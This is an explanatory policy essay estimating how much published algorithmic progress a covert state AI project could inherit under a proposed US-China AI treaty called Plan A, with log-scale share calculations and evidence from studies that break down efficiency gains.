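# How much algorithmic progress a covert AI project would inherit from published research

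## What a covert AI project could take from published research

A covert AI project is a secret effort to develop AI, usually run or protected by a state, that breaks an international agreement limiting AI. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted one, and any such agreement has to allow for a signatory that cheats. A covert project needs chips to train on and methods for using them well. It has to hide the chips, but it may be able to read about the methods, because developers who keep to the agreement (the declared projects) continue their research and, under some proposals, publish nearly all of it. In its *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* of July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project guesses that about two-thirds of algorithmic progress would reach covert projects under the most open of these publication rules, though nobody has measured that share directly.

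### Methods, chips and effective compute

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods or data that lowers the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If training a model to a certain skill level took 1,000 chips running for a month last year, and a better training recipe now needs only 250 chips for a month, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. The improvement could come from a new network design or just a better way of filtering out junk text before training.

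An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b with the much older GPT-3. The two took about the same computing power to train, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. From the scores of OpenAI's models on that exam, the essay estimates an improvement of two to five times a year. Its best guess for training as a whole is higher, about tenfold a year, but the 80% interval runs from 2 to 50, so any calculation that uses the tenfold figure is only illustrative.

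Effective compute is physical computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with 1,000 chips and methods four times as efficient as last year's has the same effective compute as someone running last year's methods on 4,000 chips. This combines both factors in one number, but it is a simplification because some methods have scale-dependent gains, meaning they help more when run with more computing power.

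AI chips come in many models, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on rated speed, which for an H100 is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A stock of 1,000 older chips with half that rating counts as 500 H100-equivalents.

### Plan A and the hidden chips

Plan A is the central agreement in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario that the project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and the world puts it off until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the project, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed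 data centres where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Companies keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work on how to make stronger ones safe.

Under that ceiling, the plan calls for capability to grow mainly through added computing power, while regulators hold back algorithmic progress. It also calls for open research, which it terms total research transparency. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, anyone may read the code, documentation and experimental results, or rent computing power in the research data centres to run experiments on half-trained models. Model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) stay in a sealed database, along with some datasets and training settings. Data can leave the site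 at no more than about one megabyte a second, which protects the weights because they are bulky. That limit still allows out about 86 gigabytes a day, enough for a great deal of code and text.

*Introducing Plan A* reports its forecasters' estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A state could train a dangerous model on some of the remaining 1.5% while everyone else keeps to the ceiling, and given enough time it might gain a decisive military advantage. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had already brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of computing power into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 is more than the roughly 500,000 that Plan A assumes for its hypothetical covert project.

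Some readers in the online discussion of *AI 2040* doubt that anyone would start a covert project. One argued that if the United States and China fear AI enough to sign a treaty limiting it, neither may want a secret project, and spies would probably uncover one. Another replied that each country would still gain power from an AI stronger than the treaty allows, however low the limit. Neither argument settles the matter, and a treaty that relies on no one cheating would not be the trustless deal that Plan A is meant to be.

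Chips are easier to track than ideas. A few companies design them, a few factories make them, the sellers keep customer records, and a large data centre draws as much electricity as a power plant produces. None of this applies to an idea. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* describes algorithmic progress as "often memorizable" and predicts that researchers who regularly go home from a secured site would report most of the algorithms to their governments. No inspector could then take the knowledge back. The plan therefore favours growth through computing power, because an extra chip in a declared data centre does not help a covert project, while a published method lets the project get more out of every chip it already has.

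### The inherited share

Let G be the efficiency gain, the factor by which the declared projects' algorithmic efficiency has grown since the agreement began. The inherited share, s, is the fraction of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, that a covert project obtains without discovering it itself. The project then inherits a factor of G to the power s:

inherited factor = G^s, or equivalently s = log(inherited factor) / log(G)

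The project inherits nothing at s = 0, so its factor is 1, and it inherits all of G at s = 1. If it inherits a factor of 10 while the frontier gains a factor of 100, its share s is one half.

The scale is logarithmic because efficiency gains multiply. Suppose G = 64, which is six doublings, and each doubling comes from a separate discovery. A project that learns four of the six has two-thirds of the discoveries, but its four doublings multiply its efficiency by 16, not by the 43 or so that is two-thirds of 64.

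With G = 100 and s = 0.67, the logarithmic reading gives a factor of about 22. A linear reading of "two-thirds of progress" gives about 67. (To be careful, the linear share should apply to the gain above the starting level, so the formula is 1 + 0.67 × (G − 1). Otherwise the project would lose a third of its efficiency on the day the agreement starts.) The distance between the readings depends heavily on G:

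| Efficiency gain (G) | Inherited, logarithmic reading | Inherited, linear reading | Shortfall behind the frontier, logarithmic | Shortfall behind the frontier, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 100 | 22 | 67 | 4.6 times | 1.5 times |
| 10,000 | 479 | 6,700 | 21 times | 1.5 times |

On the linear reading, the covert project is never more than about 1.5 times behind the frontier in efficiency. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the lag stays at about two months. On the logarithmic reading, the lag is a third of the time that has passed, or about eight months after two years and sixteen months after four. A policymaker who assumed the linear reading would conclude that publishing research gives nearly everything away, but on the logarithmic reading the declared projects have an advantage that keeps growing.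 The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* labels its two-thirds figure as the fraction of algorithms leaked and doesn't give a scale, so readers have to work out which reading is meant from the reasoning behind the estimate.

If regulators held algorithmic progress to a factor of 4 over the life of the agreement, as in the top row of the table, the choice of reading would hardly matter, and the share itself would matter much less than it does at a factor of 100. A project that inherited everything would match the frontier's efficiency, while one that inherited nothing would be four times less efficient, which is a real handicap but small compared with the difference in chips.

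### What the share counts

The inherited share applies only to what the declared projects discover after the agreement. The covert project would already have the methods that existed by then, since they are in papers, in open code and in the heads of its own engineers, and total research transparency would soon expose most of what the leading companies had kept to themselves. Counting those earlier methods makes the share look larger. If methods improved 1,000-fold in the years before the agreement and 100-fold since, the total improvement is 100,000-fold. A project with a share of 0.67 in the later progress gets a 22-fold improvement from it, and 22,000-fold overall, which is 87% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The 87% is a fair description of how good the project's methods are, but it is a poor measure of the effect of a publication rule, which can only change the later part.

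A covert project could also start with open-weight models, which are trained models that anyone can download. One objection in the discussion of *AI 2040* is that newly published techniques might make these existing models dangerously capable. If so, a covert project could skip much of the training assumed in the effective-compute picture, and no value of s would reflect that head start.

A covert project can see a published method without gaining its full efficiency. Another participant in that discussion quoted the scenario's text, which says covert projects will see "virtually all" of the algorithmic insights. This is compatible with an inherited share of two-thirds only because the share measures efficiency gained, not methods seen. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* ties the fraction to the kind of progress involved. A paper can describe an improvement in architecture, but it cannot contain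 a very large dataset. If the dataset stays sealed, a covert project may know exactly how a declared project trained its model and still lack the data that produced the improvement. Scale-dependent gains are also smaller for a project with few chips, and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn by practice and struggle to write down, may not reach it.

The size of the losses is hard to estimate by reasoning alone. A sceptic in the *AI 2040* thread imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a training dataset, with too little detail for outside academics to fully reconstruct the work. In the same scenario, European and American companies soon have something similar anyway. Both parts seem plausible, but the first would lower the share of progress a covert project inherits and the second would raise it.

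Some of the progress would have reached the covert project even without a rule requiring publication. Spies and departing employees carry methods out, and the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* allows for some leakage even when researchers may not leave the secured site. Publication therefore adds only the difference between the share the project inherits with publication and the share that would have leaked under secrecy. If, purely for illustration, the leaked share were 0.4 and G = 100, the project would inherit a factor of 6.3 under secrecy and 22 with publication, so publication would multiply its efficiency by about 3.5. Attributing the whole factor of 22 to the openness rule would overstate the rule's effect about sixfold.

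The inherited share by definition excludes whatever the covert project discovers itself, but its researchers would in time have found some of the published methods on their own. An author of *AI 2040*, discussing a different treaty under which governments dismantle the chip supply chain, imagined a covert project making one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress between 2030 and 2040 with no public frontier research to read. This was a thought experiment, not an estimate. If a project could achieve a factor of 10 to 100 alone, published research would mostly save it time and labour on discoveries it was going to make anyway, while also providing any methods it could not have found itself. An analyst who adds the project's own discoveries to the inherited factor also has to avoid counting the same method twice.

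Time matters in a second way, because a share can describe what a project ever inherits or what it has inherited so far. Imagine that every method reaches the covert project, exactly one year late. Its eventual share is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, though, the project is always ten times less efficient than the frontier. After two years it has a factor of 10 against the frontier's 100, a share of one half. After four years it has 1,000 against 10,000, a share of three-quarters. In general, with steady growth and a fixed delay d, the share at time t (once t is longer than d) is

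s(t) = 1 − d/t

whatever the rate of growth. A one-year delay thus looks like a two-thirds share at the three-year mark, like less before it and like more after it. A study that finds followers holding two-thirds of the leaders' progress at one moment cannot tell a permanent loss of a third from a one-year wait, and over a decade the two come apart: at year ten the one-year wait amounts to a share of 0.9.

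Under total research transparency, the declared projects' methods become public almost immediately, so most of the remaining delay would be the time the covert project takes to read the material, rebuild the method and test it on scarce chips. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates a single fraction for each proposed rule, without dates. It says it was not written by security experts, and asks such experts for forecasts that include the period over which algorithms leak.

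## The two-thirds estimate and what it assumes

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency. The figure is 47% for filtered transparency, which keeps research inside a secured boundary and releases redacted reports, and 14% for algorithmic security, which keeps the researchers inside as well. The plan describes these as very rough best guesses and gives no ranges. It also considers halting large-scale AI research, but gives no figure for that option because there would be no new algorithms to leak.

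The AI Futures Project drew on conversations with experts at US AI companies, direct experience at OpenAI and tabletop exercises to write the scenario. It recommends that governments adopt Plan A and predicts what would happen if they did, so the leak figures are forecasts that depend on adoption. In a list of open research questions also titled *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) reported that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remained substantially uncertain, so the plausible range around the 67% estimate is probably wide.

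### What can leave the data centre

Under total research transparency, companies develop models in research data centres and serve customers from separate inference data centres, which only run finished models. A sealed database holds the weights, some datasets and some training settings, and no human can look inside it, not even the company's own staff. A second, transparent database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems. Anyone can request an item from the transparent database, and the item then goes into a public database that also logs the requests.

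The cap of about one megabyte per second applies to everything the research site releases to the public. People who want information from the site bid for a share of that bandwidth, and a free online archive keeps a copy of whatever they extract. A covert project could therefore read most of what it needs from there without bidding or asking, leaving investigators no record of its interests.

A 60-terabyte text dataset (a hypothetical but plausible size) would use up the whole allowance for nearly two years. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each would use it up for about 12 days. Twelve days is slow but not prohibitive, and the plan treats the cap as one layer of defence on top of the sealed database.

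Filtered transparency puts the researchers, the computers, and American and Chinese auditors behind a physical boundary. Information can enter freely. Weights leave for the inference data centres, reports leave once both governments approve them, and the researchers go home. Most of the leakage is expected to come from the researchers.

Depending on how much is redacted from the reports, the regime could range from near-total transparency to something like algorithmic security. The 47% must be for some level of redaction in between, which the plan does not specify. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how cautiously AI companies recently dealt with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and where Cotra works. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers to METR's questionnaire, the companies could redact what they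 had shared, and METR could not ask them to describe their training process in detail. Reports produced on those terms would contain few usable algorithms.

Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors live on site and may not leave or send anything out. Even filtered reports are too risky, because someone could hide pieces of the model weights in innocent-looking text. The weights are still sent to the inference data centres, since customers continue to use the models. The authors consider this level of secrecy extremely difficult, and say only that it would "maybe" protect algorithms against the most capable state attackers. It is unclear whether the 14% already includes the chance that secrets leak from the site.

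### A reconstruction of the figure

The plan's only stated reason for its numbers is the split between visible methods and dataset improvements. The reasoning below is inferred from that split and the three figures, and the original derivation may differ.

Call progress portable if it can travel as text or code. Let p be the portable fraction of all progress on a logarithmic scale, u the fraction of the portable gain that a covert project obtains, and v the fraction it obtains of the rest. Then the inherited share is

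s = p × u + (1 − p) × v

The simplest assumption that yields 67% is that the covert project gets everything portable and nothing else (p = 0.67, u = 1, v = 0). Filtered transparency would then leak about 70% of the portable gain (47/67), and algorithmic security about 21%.

Other combinations fit equally well. Perhaps 80% of progress is portable and the covert project obtains 84% of it. Or perhaps 60% is portable, and the project obtains 90% of that and recovers about a third of the non-portable gain by other means. These combinations all give roughly 0.67, but new evidence would affect them differently. A study showing that outsiders can fully reproduce published methods would raise the estimate that assumes 80% portability to 0.8, but would not change an estimate that already assumes the project obtains all portable progress.

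The 67% may also not be an inherited share at all, since "leaked" could mean only that the methods become available. In that case, the inherited share would be smaller if the project failed to make some of them work. A project that realised 80% of the available gain would have a share of about 54%. With a frontier gain of a factor of 100, it would inherit a factor of 12 instead of 22.

### The assumptions behind it

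The estimate depends most directly on the mix of portable and non-portable progress. On the simplest reconstruction, the inherited share equals the portable fraction, so it would fall to 0.5 if dataset improvements made up half of all progress and rise to 0.8 if they made up a fifth. A covert project might also gain some of the non-portable part through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of another. It could pose as a customer to question the finished models, and so get some of the benefit of a sealed dataset without seeing the data. Larsen lists better ways to bound the capability gained from distillation among the open problems, and if the current bounds are too loose, the 67% estimate is too low.

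The estimate also assumes that companies comply with the publication rule. They would have strong reasons not to. Cotra points out that total transparency would essentially wipe out the intellectual property of the world's most powerful companies, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. If a company kept its best methods out of the logs, a covert project would inherit a smaller share of progress. But withholding methods would protect least against the most worrying cheats, because a government running a covert project could order companies on its own soil to hand those methods over.

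Plan A relies on monitoring devices and auditors from both governments to make the logs complete. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for verifying such a treaty are not ready to deploy. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives a chance of around 50% that the deal dissolves or degrades significantly before 2040. Publication might then stop, but a covert project would keep whatever it had already read.

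A less skilled covert team would inherit less than 67%. It cannot recruit openly or ask a paper's authors why a training run keeps failing, and it may lack the tacit knowledge they never wrote down. Plan A also predicts that monitoring of the inference data centres would prevent a covert project from secretly using declared models for AI research, which would deny the project a good deal of expert help.

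However, the team could practise at the research data centres that rent computing power to the public. A state could set up an ordinary-looking AI company, have its engineers learn the new methods on rented machines, and then move the engineers to the hidden site. If this worked, the loss from lack of skill could be small.

The methods also have to work on the project's chips. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, helped more at larger scale. If future improvements follow the same pattern, a small project would inherit a smaller share of the progress than a large one.

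A footnote in *AI 2040* recommends that regulators under Plan A steer companies toward improvements that spread poorly, such as huge libraries of training environments, hardware and software designed together, and methods that need a lot of computing power. It is hard to tell whether the 67% already includes the effect of successful steering. If it doesn't, successful steering would lower the figure, and if it does, lapses by the regulators would raise it.

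There is some reason to expect lapses. Plan A deliberately lets computing power grow, and Forethought considers the influence of scale-dependent methods moderate evidence that attempts to limit algorithmic progress without limiting computing power will be ineffective. The policy might also change. Larsen is interested in a variant that would hold back capabilities mainly by limiting computing power instead of algorithms, in response to a criticism that Plan A builds up a dangerous stock of chips that companies could redirect if regulation broke down. Under that variant, the declared projects might make more algorithmic progress and more of it might be portable, both of which could help a covert project.

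Finally, the estimate would be badly wrong if someone discovered a new paradigm, a fundamentally different way of building AI. The AI Futures Project includes such a discovery in its own scenario and calls it a "huge gift" to any covert projects. In the scenario, a team finds signs that an architecture could learn on the job from relatively little data. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice almost at once, and a public argument follows over whether to pursue it.

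Suppose the frontier has gained a factor of 100 in efficiency and a covert project has inherited a factor of 22, which is a share of 0.67 on a log scale. Someone then publishes an idea that multiplies everyone's efficiency by another 100 and needs neither sealed data nor many chips. The frontier's gain is now 10,000 and the project's inheritance is about 2,200, so its share rises to about five-sixths. A paradigm that depended on enormous datasets would lower the share.

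Several of these assumptions could fail together. A paradigm that works with little data would make progress more portable, and it might also reduce a small project's disadvantage and make the regulators' steering ineffective. Varying one assumption at a time would therefore understate the chance of a very high share.

### How much publication adds

The plan's three figures give an estimate of how much publication itself would add to the leak. The leak would be 67% under total transparency, which is 20 percentage points more than under filtered transparency (47%) and 53 more than under algorithmic security (14%).

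On the logarithmic scale these differences translate directly into factors of efficiency. The project inherits G^0.67 under total transparency and G^0.47 under filtered transparency, and dividing one by the other leaves G^0.20. The table applies this to three possible frontier gains:

| Frontier gain (G) | Inherited, total transparency | Inherited, filtered transparency | Inherited, algorithmic security | Multiplier from publishing, against filtered | Multiplier from publishing, against algorithmic security |
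|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 22 | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 11 |

The gap between filtered transparency and algorithmic security is 33 points, larger than the 20 points between filtered and total transparency. If the guesses are about right, confining researchers and cutting off reports would protect more progress than ending open publication. A government that banned publication but did not confine its researchers would still fail to protect nearly half of the progress.

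The baseline is plausibly high. In 2025, the same group's AI 2027 scenario predicted that highly valuable algorithmic secrets would leak through espionage. Lohn (2026), testifying to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, listed algorithms and tacit knowledge about training among the things China may want to steal, along with model weights and chips. Neither source supports the specific figure of 47%. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* gives no figure for ordinary corporate secrecy, so its numbers can't be used to estimate how much total transparency would add to what already leaks.

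The 20-point difference may be less sensitive than the 67% itself to errors in the portable fraction. Assuming filtered transparency always leaks 70% of what publication would, a share of 50% under total transparency would give a difference of 15 points, and a share of 85% would give about 25. An error in the 70% matters more. If engineers going home took 90% of the portable gain with them, publication would add only about 7 points.

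All of this assumes that the frontier gains the same amount under any regime, which may not be true. *AI 2040* argues that publication would slow algorithmic progress, because a company has less reason to race for a new method if its competitors will see it immediately. A critic in the plan's online discussion replied that free sharing has caused most technological progress, and cited Google's publication of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

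Whether total transparency raises or lowers the frontier's gain could matter as much as the leak rate. With a frontier gain of 100, a covert project under filtered transparency inherits a factor of 8.7. If total transparency reduced the frontier's gain to 25, the project would inherit about the same factor, despite its larger share. If total transparency raised the gain to 200, the project would inherit a factor of 35.

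### Asking the question better

The forecasts that the plan calls for from security experts should begin with a defined scale. An organiser could ask, "If the declared projects become 100 times more efficient, how many times more efficient will a covert project become through what it learns from them?" An answer of 22 corresponds to a share of 0.67 on a logarithmic scale. If the question were instead what fraction of algorithms will leak, experts would have to guess whether the fraction is linear or logarithmic.

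The question also needs dates and a description of the covert project. Forecasters could give answers for one, three and ten years after the agreement, for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents and a stated number of engineers. Comparing answers across dates would show which forecasters expect a delay and which expect a permanent loss.

It would help to ask about the components separately, because no one group of experts is well placed to guess the combined figure. Machine learning engineers may know how much recent progress came from data, while counterintelligence officers may know more about what departing staff can carry out. The organiser could ask for the portable fraction, the leak rate under each regime, the portion of a leaked method's gain that a hidden team would achieve, and the further loss from having fewer chips. The same people should answer for all three regimes, so that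 their answers give the added share directly. They should also say which components they expect to be correlated.

Independent forecasters matter because members of one team share information and assumptions. *USG Role in Advanced AI Development*, a study of whether the US government will lead a future project to build advanced AI, offers a workable model. Its organisers recruited six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy, and gave them data on who had developed earlier innovations such as the computer and the atomic bomb. The panel followed the IDEA procedure ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). A similar panel on algorithm leaks would need security specialists and people who have tried to reproduce frontier methods, and its historical data would include cases of imitation and espionage.

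A survey should collect ranges rather than point estimates, and from several forecasters, to capture both each forecaster's uncertainty and the disagreement among them. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a study of experts' forecasts about AI, each of these two sources accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

The organiser should then publish the individual answers as well as the average. If one forecaster expects a share of 0.40 and another 0.94, their average share is 0.67, which gives a factor of 22 when the frontier gains a factor of 100. But their individual shares give factors of 6.3 and 76, which average 41. A government worried mainly about the worst case would want to know about the factor of 76.

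The panel could also forecast some results that will be known soon, such as how much of a newly published method's gain an outside team will achieve within a year using a thirtieth of the original computing power. An organiser could score those forecasts and give more weight to the panellists who did well.

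## Evidence from breaking down efficiency gains

One way to test the two-thirds estimate without polling forecasters is to take past progress apart. An analyst lists the innovations that made training cheaper, measures the gain from each, judges what fraction of that gain a covert project could use, and averages the fractions. Efficiency gains multiply, so each fraction gets a weight equal to the logarithm of its gain. With gains g₁, g₂ and so on, and usable fractions f₁, f₂ and so on, the inherited share is

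s = (f₁ log g₁ + f₂ log g₂ + …) / (log g₁ + log g₂ + …)

Here is an invented example with four entries. The optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's weights during training. Training environments are simulated tasks that a model practises and receives a score for.

| Source of the gain | Frontier's gain | Usable fraction | Factor the covert project gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 3 | 1 | 3 |
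| Optimiser | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Data and training environments | 4 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Hardware co-design | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total | 27 | 0.61 | 7.4 |

If the data gain were 16x instead of 4x, the frontier's total would be 108 and the share would fall to 0.52. The covert project would inherit a larger factor (11 instead of 7.4), but the frontier would be almost ten times as efficient as the project, up from less than four times.

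The share depends as much on the usable fraction assumed for data as on the size of the data gain. With the gain back at 4x, the share would be 0.73 if that fraction were 0.6 and 0.48 if it were zero. Published research provides a fair amount of evidence on the weights but much less on the usable fractions.

### How large the total is

The gains on the list should multiply to the total improvement, so an estimate of the total shows how much the list leaves out. Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and kept about 231 models with a known size, amount of training data and publication date. To these they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting the next piece of text) from its size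 N and its training data D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants. The formula accounts for algorithmic progress by letting the effective values of N and D grow exponentially with the calendar year, as if each later model were bigger and trained on more data than it really was. The growth rate that best fits the test results is the estimated rate of progress. In the paper's preferred version, the computing power needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% interval around 5 to 14 months), which is about 2.7-fold progress a year.

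Parker Whitfill objected to the method in a 2025 note on selection bias. The fit assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods, but some have better ones and may choose how much computing power to use based on that. If developers with better methods also train bigger models, the fit attributes some of the methods' gains to computing power and underestimates progress. If small teams mostly publish when a clever method has let them compete, it overestimates progress. Epoch AI, in an essay whose author also worked on the 2024 estimate, calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and reports that growth could be up to nine times slower than that estimate.

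Later researchers put the total at about 22,000x, but it is unclear how "nine times slower" changes that figure. Taken literally as a slower exponential growth rate, it would shrink the total to about 3x. If it means only that the final total is roughly ten times too high, 2,200x would remain. In both cases, the inherited share would stay the same if every entry on the list shrank in proportion on the logarithmic scale. But nobody can say how complete a list is while the total is this uncertain.

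### What the gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000x efficiency gain by measuring its parts. They began with ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million weights. In each ablation, they swapped one component of the model for an older version, retrained the model, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss.

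Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the simple formula applied inside each layer) improved efficiency by 1.17x, and a newer way of encoding word positions by 1.44x. Changing where and how the network rescales its internal signals gave 1.87x, and a modern optimiser gave 1.67x. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. All the tested changes together gave 7.9x, including the move to the Transformer from the older LSTM design, which processes text one step at a time. Adding rough figures from other papers for data, tokenisers (which cut text into pieces) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each piece of text) brought the total to about 76x, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

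Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with computing power. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach one loss level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the fitted curves to a typical 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, they estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360x. This combines 352x from the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7x from the "Chinchilla" rule of spending less of the budget on model size and more on data, and about 2.6x from everything else. On a logarithmic scale, these account for 72%, 16% and 12% of the total gain.

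Google published the Transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule in 2022. A covert project reading the literature in those years would have seen the methods behind 88% of the reconstructed progress. This is fairly strong evidence that the biggest advances can be conveyed in a paper, although an outsider's list of innovations will contain mostly published ones.

The exact weights are less reliable because Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight older Nvidia chips over three days, then extrapolated to training runs many thousands of times larger. When they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% either way, holding the curves fixed at a point inside the tested range, the estimated total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. The Transformer and Chinchilla still accounted for most of it.

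### Better data or better algorithms

In its plan, the AI Futures Project expects improvements in datasets to leak less than other progress, so how much a covert project would inherit depends most on the share of progress that comes from data. The Epoch AI essay argues that most recent progress may have come from data. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At tenfold progress a year, that would mean a million-fold difference in efficiency, yet their designs are not that different. Meanwhile, developers have moved from raw web text to heavily filtered and often synthetic data, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including training environments.

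Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this experimentally. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han describe the data gain as 3.24 times as large, but the inherited share depends on the logarithms of the gains. On that scale, data contributed 66% of the progress and models 34%.

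Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger-scale comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in efficiency, though the paper reporting it claims 10x for its own new dataset. The table below combines the 3x figure with the reconstruction from 2012, with and without the LSTM-to-Transformer step, and shows both beside the result from Patel and Han. The combinations are rough because the studies used different tests and different amounts of computing power.

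| Source of the weights | Data gain | Other gains | Weight on data | Share if no data gain transfers | Share if half does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023, with 3x for data | 3 | 3,360 | 12% | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The same, without the LSTM-to-Transformer step | 3 | 9.6 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 12 | 3.7 | 66% | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Two of the six shares are 0.67, but this is mostly luck and so only weak support for the plan's estimate. The table is more useful for showing how much the share depends on the starting year. A covert project would already have the Transformer when an agreement began, so the rows that exclude it are the better guide to ordinary progress. The top row is closer to what would happen if someone made and published a discovery as large as the Transformer during the agreement.

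The share of a data gain that would transfer is harder to estimate. Patel and Han used only public datasets, so a covert project could have obtained their entire 12-fold gain by downloading files. Even if the declared projects kept their datasets secret, they would publish the filtering code, and a state could run it on its own copy of the web. The state would have more trouble reproducing data that the declared projects had paid experts to write, or thousands of purpose-built training environments.

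Distillation could make up for some of this. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took about 3% as much computing power to train. For data, a usable fraction of one half seems a reasonable middle guess, but no experiment supports that specific number.

These studies also leave out most of post-training, the stages that follow pretraining and teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Epoch AI cites an estimate of a roughly 10x efficiency gain from early reasoning models, measured on science and mathematics questions. Adding a 10x entry to Patel and Han's figures would give post-training 38% of the total weight. Assuming half the data gain transferred, the inherited share would be 0.80 if the project could use all of the post-training gain and 0.42 if it could use none. The published reinforcement learning method (training by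 trial and reward) would increase how much of that gain the project could use, while the sealed environments needed to run it would reduce it.

### Gains that depend on scale

The fits by Gundlach and colleagues give an idea of how much of a scale-dependent method's advantage is lost when a project has fewer chips. The removable part of the loss scales with computing power to the power −0.093 for a modern Transformer and −0.067 for an LSTM. The ratio of these exponents is about 1.39, so the Transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grows roughly with computing power to the power 0.39. Ten times as much computing power makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

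If a future method improved with scale at that same rate, the usable fraction would be the logarithm of its gain at the covert project's scale divided by the logarithm of its gain at the frontier's scale. The table gives this fraction for two such methods, one worth 10x at the frontier and another worth 350x, which is about the size of the step from LSTMs to early Transformers.

| Frontier's advantage in computing power | Value to the project of a 10x method | Usable fraction | Value to the project of a 350x method | Usable fraction |
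|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 times | 2.7x | 0.43 | 94x | 0.78 |
| 100 times | 1.7x | 0.22 | 59x | 0.70 |
| 300 times | 1.1x | 0.04 | 38x | 0.62 |

Plan A starts with a gap of about 30x between the declared projects and the covert project. If the declared projects grew tenfold, the gap would reach about 300x, and a 10x method whose gains depend strongly on scale would be nearly useless to the covert project.

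Perhaps few methods behave this way. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference in slope between a modern Transformer and one with four of its components reverted to older versions, and little difference between optimisers. When a method barely changes the slope, the usable fraction of its gain stays near 1 however few chips the project has.

A covert project would also be small only in relative terms. With 500,000 H100-equivalents running for a month at 40% of their rated speed, it could perform about 10²⁷ operations, tens of thousands of times the 2023 budget in the reconstruction. The project would get the full benefit of any method whose gains level off below that scale. It would be at a disadvantage with methods whose gains keep growing beyond that scale, and experiments on tiny models can't show how common those will be.

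Better data may help a smaller project more than a larger one. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for mediocre text, while large models can absorb a lot of it. But their models were far smaller than anything a state would train in secret, so the benefit of filtering might differ only slightly between a covert model and a frontier model.

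Scale dependence can also distort G, the frontier's measured gain. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in how much computing power is used. The series' efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. Plan A would let computing power rise for years, so an analyst with an old baseline could mistake the effect of extra chips for new algorithms and conclude that the covert project had missed discoveries that nobody had actually made.

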